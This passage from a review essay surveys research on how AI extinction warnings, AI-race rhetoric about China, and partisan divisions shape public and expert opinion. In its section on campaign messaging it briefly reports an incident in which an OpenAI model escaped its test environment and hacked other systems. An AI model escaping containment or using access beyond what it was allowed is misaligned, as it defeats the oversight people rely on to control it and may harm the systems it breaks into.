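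Among people who doubted climate change or were only moderately convinced of it, the gloomy message also reduced support for climate policies. It did not reduce average support in the whole sample, where most people were firm believers. A message that reduces support among doubters but not believers widens the gap between them, which is issue polarisation. An extinction warning might do the same if it alienated people who regard superintelligence as science fiction.

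The exercise that raised policy support most, by 2.6%, asked people to write a letter for a child to read years later, describing what they were doing about climate change now. Receiving a letter seems less effective. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that participants who read messages written as if by a child or another person in the future were no more likely to support climate policies or to donate than participants who read plain facts. The letter-writing exercise made people think about their own actions rather than read a story.

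The sharing result may also help explain why apocalyptic rhetoric is so common. If people share gloomy messages more readily than other kinds, those messages will be prominent in public debate even if they don't lead anyone to act.

### What headlines about extinction change

The largest experiments on extinction warnings tested whether such warnings make people care less about the harms AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three studies with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

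Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening paragraphs. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the style would be the same across groups.

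The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
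| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it. Concern fell by 0.42 in the second study, the only sign of distraction, but the fall just missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

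These results are good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out other worries. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure, because participants answered within minutes of reading. Participants also rated each worry separately, so they could become more worried about everything at once, whereas a voter or legislator has to choose which problem comes first.

### Whose attention is limited?

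Most people who claim that doom talk distracts are concerned with its effects on industry, public debate and policy, which Hoes and Gilardi's survey ratings do not measure. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from articles by its supporters, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. In this reconstruction, talk of extinction attracts hype and investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of today's.

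Swoboda and colleagues doubt the argument. They think ChatGPT's success explains the rise in investment more simply than extinction warnings do, and they point out that extra money could pay for work on both present and future dangers. They also note that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the *Statement on AI Risk* alongside the executives. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. Even so, people who say the warnings are a distraction should be able to show what would have happened without them, but the articles that Swoboda and colleagues examine mostly just assert the link.

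The most specific version of the claim about distraction is that institutions, like people, can attend to only so much at once. Legislators have a fixed number of days to debate bills, and a newspaper has one front page. Four researchers make this argument in a passage quoted in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a forum post that disputes the claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view of the evidence. Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. To find out, researchers would have to track news stories, grants and bills over time and account for other influences on them.

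Some members of the public do treat the two kinds of risk as competing priorities, but they rank extinction from AI lower. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of people agreed with the wording of the *Statement on AI Risk* and 26% disagreed. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common objection, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems matter more, particularly climate change.

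### A reading packet and a lecture

Five headlines give readers only weak exposure to such warnings. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used stronger material in a side test for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study of whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. They gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms, and kept the 97 who passed a reading test.

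After reading it, these people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that safety testing can prevent harm. It was unclear whether they became more worried that humans would lose control of AI, the central fear in most extinction warnings. The result on safety testing bears directly on efficacy because testing is one of the main protections that developers and governments offer. People who lose faith in it might give up or might demand something stronger.

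The evidence for that result is weaker than the evidence on AI's overall effect. Hou and colleagues compared the same people before and after, with no comparison group for this analysis. They also asked different questions about safety testing each time, always in the same order, so part of the change may come from the questions. They worded the question about AI's effect on society the same way both times.

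A lecture is a stronger intervention still. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. He then discussed his case for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections he had gathered beforehand. Questions from the audience followed. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

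The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and this was a move of only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
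|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall in the experts' estimates comes from just two people. Before the event, people's knowledge of the arguments had no clear relation to how dangerous they thought AI was. Afterwards, those who had known less gave higher estimates. Either the newcomers were catching up with arguments the others had already taken into account, or they were less able to see the weaknesses in what they heard.

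The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of those who answered both times already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question, without the clause about unimpeded development, was 5%. Comparing each person's two answers can show that the views of interested people are not fixed, but not how the same talk would affect people who would never have come. About half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and those who left early may have been the least convinced.

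There was also no comparison group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic speak for equally long. Some people may have raised their estimates because they sensed what the speaker, Soares, hoped for, although they answered anonymously. Soares was a co-author of the paper and president of an institute that campaigns against superintelligence. Perhaps most relevant to cooperation, agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to grow. It rose only from 93% to 96%, and nobody recorded whether anyone acted on it afterwards.

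### From concern to action

Campaigners have paid for much of the research on whether messages lead people to act, because they want to know which ones to use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

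Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the six messages, and the person chose the most and least compelling. The message about jobs ranked first, the one about children also did well, and the one about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth.

This method shows which messages people prefer, but not how strongly any of them works, because a person moved by all 18 messages and a person moved by none could give identical answers. It also doesn't measure action, since nobody had to sign or send anything. Each theme had only three messages, so a single unpopular one about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental-health theme. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw the threat to them as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. By Witte's theory, a threat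 that people think they can deal with by themselves is a poor basis for a political campaign.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction warnings have little effect: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. *The Day After*, the 1983 film about nuclear war, is hard to reconcile with these reasons, because they count it as a campaign success. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the Second World War.

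The third reason may lie more in how people usually describe extinction than in extinction itself. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI danger. Half the stories followed one victim and half gave statistics. Every story increased concern, but those about a victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The story that increased concern most was about an invented victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one set in the future. Writers can evidently make a catastrophe concrete before it happens, though this experiment, too, measured only concern.

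Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Its Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between widespread worry about AI and the small number of people who campaign on it. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the group's trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Each person read about one kind of harm, chosen at random, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

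By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The post gives only this overall figure, so it doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often. Extinction's score of 14 means it came far behind the leading theme, not that 14% of readers acted. Extinction was the weakest theme in both tests, but jobs came first in the American test and well behind environmental harm in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental theme.

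The same post contrasts a London march against AI extinction risk in February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march. But fear-appeal theory would also predict an advantage for the petition, because residents knew what they wanted stopped and could expect a few thousand signatures to matter.

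A campaign about jobs or children may attract more people without reducing the risk of extinction. Its supporters may lose interest once they have won retraining schemes or age limits for chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues expect general pressure for regulation to lead to rules against larger dangers. The forum post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent, because outrage over a girl's death helped produce a law that ministers have since extended to other harms. Neither the message test nor the trial examined whether people recruited through one worry later support action on another.

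Extinction warnings may also work by persuading a few influential people, even if most voters are unmoved, and that effect wouldn't show up in a sample of the general public. The post, which argues against using the warnings on the public, credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures.

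Campaigners also don't have to choose one theme. In July and August 2026 the message-testing firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and only then turning to future catastrophes. The firm says this order worked with all four groups. Focus groups are small and have no comparison group, so the recommendation is a promising idea more than a finding. It does suggest that the earlier rankings may already be out of date, because they predate the July 2026 break-in, which gave campaigners a real example of AI escaping control.

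The political scientists David Barker and David Bearce (2013) found that Americans who believed in the Second Coming were less likely than others to support government action on global warming. They suggest that people who expect the world to end have less reason to protect its distant future. The finding is a correlation, and believers differ from other Americans in many ways. An extinction warning about AI also differs from prophecy, because it describes an end that people could prevent. But listeners who conclude that superintelligence is inevitable have as little reason to act as people who believe God has already decided when the world will end.

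### Hostility, the missing measurement

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI regulation and feelings about AI, but none concerned feelings towards other people. Hou and colleagues, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares didn't measure hostility either. These studies provide no evidence either way on whether extinction warnings make people despise AI developers, accelerationists or anyone else.

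Terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues use to explain why people dismiss extinction warnings, predicts such hostility. It holds that reminders of death make people defend their own view of the world. In a 1989 experiment, Rosenblatt and colleagues had some American judges answer questions about their own death before setting bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those judges set bail at an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. If the theory is right, telling people that AI may kill them could make them harsher towards anyone who offends their values, including people who have nothing to do with AI.

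In *Many Labs 4* (2022), 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants repeated another of the theory's standard experiments, which had found that thinking about death makes Americans prefer a writer who praises their country to one who criticises it. They found no such effect. This weakens both the prediction of hostility and the claim that people reject extinction warnings because the thought of death makes them defensive.

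Whether a warning names a culprit probably matters more than whether it mentions death. "These companies are gambling with your children's lives" gives listeners someone to blame, whereas "AI could kill everyone" does not. The accusation may also be better at getting people to act, since it identifies someone to pressure. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* concedes that outrage mobilises people but raises concerns about where it leads. If those concerns are justified, the same sentence could increase both petition signatures and contempt, and it would look successful in an experiment that measured only signatures.

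Researchers could cheaply test whether naming a culprit changes how people respond to a warning of AI catastrophe. They could give one group a warning that names a culprit, a second the same warning without one, and a third an unrelated text. They could then invite everyone to sign a real petition, ask how warmly they feel towards AI developers and towards people who disagree with them about AI, and see whether they would accept a compromise proposed by the other side.

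## Message experiments and polls on rivalry with China

The experiments on extinction warnings mostly didn't mention rivals. Talk of an AI race always involves a rival, and in the American debate it is nearly always China. People who hear such talk may come to think that safety rules help the rival, or they may decide that a race between two armed powers is the real danger. Pollsters have asked Americans about this many times since 2025, but the only large experiment was done earlier.

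### Three news articles

In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) divided 2,000 Americans at random into four groups. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and cyber operations. Three of the groups then read a short news article:

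- a nationalist article, making the case for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official
- an article on the risks of an arms race, with a warning that it could make a catastrophic war more likely and a quotation from Elon Musk
- an article on common humanity, with the same warning of war but a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for everyone's good

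The fourth group, the control, read no article. All four groups then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

Only the article on the risks of an arms race changed opinion. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced support for more military investment by 27%, though they don't explain what the 27% is a percentage of. They report no matching rise in support for cooperation.

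The nationalist article had no detectable effect, but this doesn't show that race talk is harmless. The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding a little more race talk, not how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned a race. The successful result is also puzzling, because the common-humanity article contained the same warning of war and changed nothing. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive than Hawking, or the appeal to humanity diluted the warning. The result could also be luck, since three articles and two statements give six chances of finding an effect.

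People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, which may be the more useful finding. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other to the same degree. Many Americans evidently didn't see arming and cooperating as alternatives. There is only weak evidence for Zhang and Dafoe's view that readers of the arms-race article were more likely to see a conflict between them. The correlation was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group, according to their appendix, *Additional data analysis results*. With about 500 people in each group, a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

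This result about military AI dates from years before ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a similar scale. The danger in the articles was war between two countries. No article described a superintelligence escaping control or a winner dominating the world for good.

### Pilots that are too small

Later experiments posted on LessWrong came closer to that scenario, but with far fewer people. The pilot, with 42 participants, used a crisis story in which China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike. Of those who read the story, 38% authorised the strike. Participants who read the story then rated future cooperation between the two countries as 5 to 9 percentage points more likely than the other group did. For example, they put the chance of mutual inspections of AI laboratories at 28%, compared with 23%.

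Two further pilots, with 39 and 40 Americans, measured people's own attitudes instead of their forecasts. One used a series of questions to lead participants to consider whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. The other reused the crisis scenario. Neither significantly changed support for cooperation. In the crisis scenario, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised a strike, but the two groups supported cooperation about equally afterwards.

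These samples are too small to support a conclusion in either direction. In the first pilot, 38% was about eight of 21 people, and the true share among similar people could be from about 18% to 62%. With 20 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is three times the average effect of fear appeals. Detecting an average-sized effect would take about 190 people per group. The two later pilots could therefore have missed a real effect, and the effect in the first could be due to chance.

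Support also had little room to rise, because agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI averaged more than 6 on a seven-point scale in both later pilots. However, 79 people are too few to show what a country's population thinks.

### Wanting to win and wanting rules

Polls can measure how many people accept the claim that winning the AI race with China matters most, but not how hearing such rhetoric affects them. The results depend heavily on which question is asked.

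RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 Americans conducted that spring. Respondents rated the importance of the United States being the world leader in AI "development and use" from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). About 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher. Ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical, with 38% choosing 10. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest America must win.

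A year later, opinion looked less emphatic. For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence (AI)". In response, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat, and 22% said not too important or not at all. The share answering extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and more than twice as high among people over 65 as among those under 30.

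Much of the difference between the two surveys could come from the cutoff each organisation used rather than from a change in opinion. Adding Pew's "somewhat" answers gives 77%, close to RAND's 72%. Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was, but fewer than half thought it very important for their country to lead.

Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes polls by his firm, Change Research, that tested what people would give up for the lead in AI, which the two surveys above did not. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred tighter regulation of AI even if it meant, in the article's words, "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Even on that condition, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, a majority of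 2,299 voters had preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. A majority in the same survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development.

Since both were majorities of the same sample, some voters must have held both views. The two views are compatible, and a survey that asks about each separately doesn't make people choose between them. A politician could accurately quote half of the March 2025 survey as support for racing and the other half as support for regulation. To learn which goal people would give up first, pollsters have to make them choose, and in these polls people were more willing to give up the lead.

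How a poll describes the loss probably matters too. The Change Research question described it mildly, as "potentially ceding the lead", and a voter could choose strict rules while doubting that the United States would fall behind. Aschenbrenner warns of permanent domination by a dictatorship. In the terms of the race models, the poll's wording made the winner's advantage look small, which makes restraint easier to choose. A question about strict rules "even if China gained lasting military control over the United States" would test Aschenbrenner's stronger warning and might get a very different answer.

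The survey reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) is weaker evidence about trade-offs. It found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that America's lead over China in technology is important. This does not show that people would give up some of that lead to get either policy.

The sponsors' interests differ. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned the survey that Jones reported, represents musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens, so it gains if politicians think guardrails win votes. Change Research has worked mostly for Democratic and progressive campaigns and sells access to its data. Swartz's article gives neither the percentages nor the full wording of the question about the trade-off. RAND does much of its research for the American government, though it paid for this survey from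 its own income and philanthropic gifts. Pew has the least obvious stake, because it takes no positions on policy, but it didn't ask about the trade-off.

### A choice between whole policies

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a better method for studying trade-offs. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, left control to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the combinations varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each feature affected people's choices without asking them directly.

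People chose a proposal that put safety first about 56% of the time and one that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. Respondents in the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant.

The results on international rules were less encouraging for anyone who wants a treaty. People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international regulation to national, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Any pause would need the agreement of both the United States and China. In all seven countries, support for international rules was higher for AI in warfare than the average for AI in the workplace and policing, so an agreement on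 weapons might find more support.

However, none of the proposals mentioned a rival, so the experiment shows that Americans put safety ahead of innovation in general but doesn't test whether they would still do so after hearing a speech about China.

### Chinese opinion

Surveys in China suggest that the public there is more concerned about rivalry with the United States than about danger from AI. For the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), 2,000 adults rated 17 threats to China from 1 to 5. Strategic competition with the United States came first, at 3.60, while uncontrolled AGI and superintelligence came thirteenth, at 2.86. Nearly 79% thought that the United States was trying to contain China's rise. In Nathan Sears's terms, many more people there are receptive to the story of a nation in danger than to the story of humanity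 in danger.

The same survey included an experiment on hostile news, though the news was about trade, not AI. People who read nothing rated the United States at 40.7 out of 100. The rating was 35.3 among those who read negative reports about trade between the two countries, 48.1 among those who read positive reports and 49.8 among those who read neutral ones. Critics of race talk fear this kind of effect, where negative coverage increases dislike of the other country. The report includes no significance tests, and the centre, which is part of Tsinghua University, lists explaining China's policy positions as one of its aims.

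In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues found in 2025 that only 17% of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend, but that a majority still wanted their government to combine cooperation with containment.

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two leading universities, in April 2024. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26% agreed. Yet only 17% were worried that AI could threaten the human race, and more opposed a six-month pause than supported one. Many students therefore saw a need for cooperation without being worried about human extinction.

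Corvino and Li caution that the Chinese government also supports cooperation, and that respondents had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid. Some may therefore have expressed support because it was the safe answer. The students' views may matter more than those of most samples because many of them will go on to influential jobs, but they did not yet hold those jobs when surveyed.

### Officials

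American policy has moved further towards racing than American voters have. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", while majorities in the Change Research polls took the opposite view. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it approved.

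National security practitioners sound less sure when they answer in confidence. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners, conducted between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had served in government or still did. Asked to weigh speed against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Most (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed. In addition, 54% expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely.

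These answers suggest that officials care about more than winning. Their support for agreements might still not lead to any, because respondents rated international coordination as the least effective of the protections against catastrophe that the survey listed. In Kim Witte's terms, they saw the threat but had little confidence in that remedy.

The sample may lean towards caution. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, a method that tends to attract people who already worry about AI, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the work. The respondents also included former officials and outside experts, so the results don't show what current decision-makers think.

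Officials and their advisers may also sound more hawkish than they are. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) tested this in 2023 with 495 foreign policy professionals, mostly at think tanks. The survey was about China in general, not AI. Half had to give their names before answering, and the rest stayed anonymous. Overall, giving a name made no difference, contrary to the main prediction. But among the 22% who said that they or their colleagues had felt pressure to express certain views on China, those who gave their names sounded more hawkish.

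That second result is tentative, because it concerns only about 108 people and Cerny and Truex had not planned to analyse them separately. Of the 495 respondents, 15 worked in government at the time, and only 6.3% of the people invited completed the survey. But interviews with 55 professionals support the result. Several said they framed their advice in terms of threat to make it more persuasive, which Cerny and Truex call "discourse mirroring".

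In these data, talk of a race with China appears to influence voters less than it influences official policy. Almost nothing is known about how far it has changed officials' own views, because none of these surveys compared officials who were given a race message with officials who were given a different one. If discourse mirroring is common, a confidential survey would also miss part of the effect, because an adviser who privately wants inspections and a treaty may still write memos about beating China, and the minister who reads them won't know the adviser's private view.

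## Surveys and text analysis: how polarised the debate is

Public argument can make voters look more divided, and advisers more hawkish, than they are. Angry people post more on social media than calm ones, so the most heated exchanges are a poor guide to what most people think. Researchers can use surveys to check how divided voters are, and have begun to analyse interviews and lists of co-authors to do the same for experts.

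### American voters

Democrats and Republicans are about equally worried about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found this in a June 2025 survey, after several years in which Republicans had been more worried. A year later, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference in how risky the parties thought AI was for society. Strict measures also appeal to both parties. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, nearly equal shares of each party said developers should hold off building AI until they can control it (Tech.co, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, 2026).

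Answers differ more by party when pollsters ask how fast AI is moving, how serious the danger is or whether the government has done enough. The clearest examples come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The gap was smaller in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll by the progressive organisation Navigator Research.

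| View | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Don't build AI until it is controllable | Tech.co, June 2026 | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Want more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
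| Government has regulated too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

At least half of each party takes the same side on every question except the last. That one counts only people who call the risks "very serious", so it measures how strongly people feel as well as what they think. The question about whether the government has done too little is also partly about President Trump, and a Democrat who dislikes him may say yes without having thought much about AI. These gaps are real but modest by American standards. Pollsters regularly find the parties more than 40 points apart on how urgently the government should deal with climate change.

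Some measures have such broad support that the parties can't be deeply split over them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% of people favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, just over half of them would have favoured the standards even if everyone who didn't was a Republican.

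### Whether the gap has grown

The party gap on regulation was stable in the first half of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center polled people in February and March and again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, so the gap narrowed from 24 points to 22, a change well within the margin of error. Opinion in both parties shifted much more on data centres, an issue that has little to do with extinction. Opposition to building one nearby rose by 12 points among Democrats, to 69%, and by 15 among Republicans, to 54%.

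Opinion about extinction itself has divided, at least by ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, compared with 61% and 44% now. Conservatives were three points more concerned than liberals in 2023, and liberals are now 17 points more concerned than conservatives. As the warnings grew louder, concern rose among liberals and barely changed among conservatives.

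Opinions of AI companies have also split by party. The Washington Times (2026) reported an Axios and Harris poll of corporate reputations in which Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies similarly in 2024. By 2026, Democrats had hardly any favourable views of them, while Republicans had become more positive. However, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group, though they were still the most trusting. Gallup asked about businesses in general, so Republicans may view the companies that build AI favourably and still distrust other businesses that use it.

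The long-run trend is only of limited help in judging how the warnings affected opinion. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. The jump coincided with the release of ChatGPT and the first famous extinction warnings, so either could have caused it. The share was almost unchanged after three more years of warnings, but the question was about daily life, not survival, and the latest survey came before the alarming events of that summer and autumn.

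Rivalry with other countries divides the parties more than the danger of losing control does. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but that they disagreed more about competition with other countries and about environmental harm. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to value staying ahead. Talk of a race may therefore divide the parties more than extinction warnings do.

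Neither party has a clear lead yet in public trust on AI. Asked which party they trusted to handle AI better, 23% of Labow's respondents chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. This leaves room for a bipartisan law, but politicians could also gain from making AI a party issue.

### Why experts disagree about extinction

Experts who discuss extinction in public are more sharply divided than voters. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, an American programme on which many prominent AI researchers have appeared. They extracted 209 conclusions about AI as a threat to human existence, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 (8%) neutral. Neutral conclusions were more common on jobs (15%) and on what AI does to human relationships (34%).

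The method is designed to find where two arguments disagree. Several language models break each argument into its premises and label each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They also add premises that the speaker left unstated, which 76% of arguments in the whole collection needed. The models then compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs, including arguments from speakers who have never met.

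Koçak and colleagues removed pairs in which one speaker had supplied both arguments, which left 9,182 pairs on extinction. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of these pairs, compared with 37% of pairs on jobs and 26% on relationships. For each incompatible pair, the models listed the premises that clashed and identified the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. Because speakers use some kinds of premise more often than others, Koçak and colleagues compared each kind's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises in the arguments.

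| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements about extinction | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about causes | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Present facts | 19% | 39% |
| Value judgements | 11% | 17% |

In a reconstructed exchange, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a mistake. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they largely agree about what current AI can do. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which would give people time to develop countermeasures, and thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to rewrite themselves and thinks that a single failure could be irreversible.

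This is encouraging, because research can in principle settle questions about causes and forecasts can be checked against events, whereas a clash of values may need a political bargain. But agreement may not come soon. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts from both sides discussed their differences for months. It also traced the dispute to forecasts and causes, yet the participants' views hardly converged. Koçak and colleagues fear that the disagreement could become one of identity before the evidence arrives, after which evidence would matter less.

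The 209 conclusions come from guests chosen by one host, and an interviewer has good reasons to invite people with strong opinions, so they can't be read as a poll of experts. A talkative guest can also contribute several conclusions, and sorting every conclusion into three groups hides the difference between a 10% and a 99% estimate of the risk of extinction. The finding about values is also uncertain because speakers left 42% of their value judgements unstated. The models had to guess at many of these, and wrong guesses could hide a real conflict. Human coders checked the extracted arguments of only thirty speakers.

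### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

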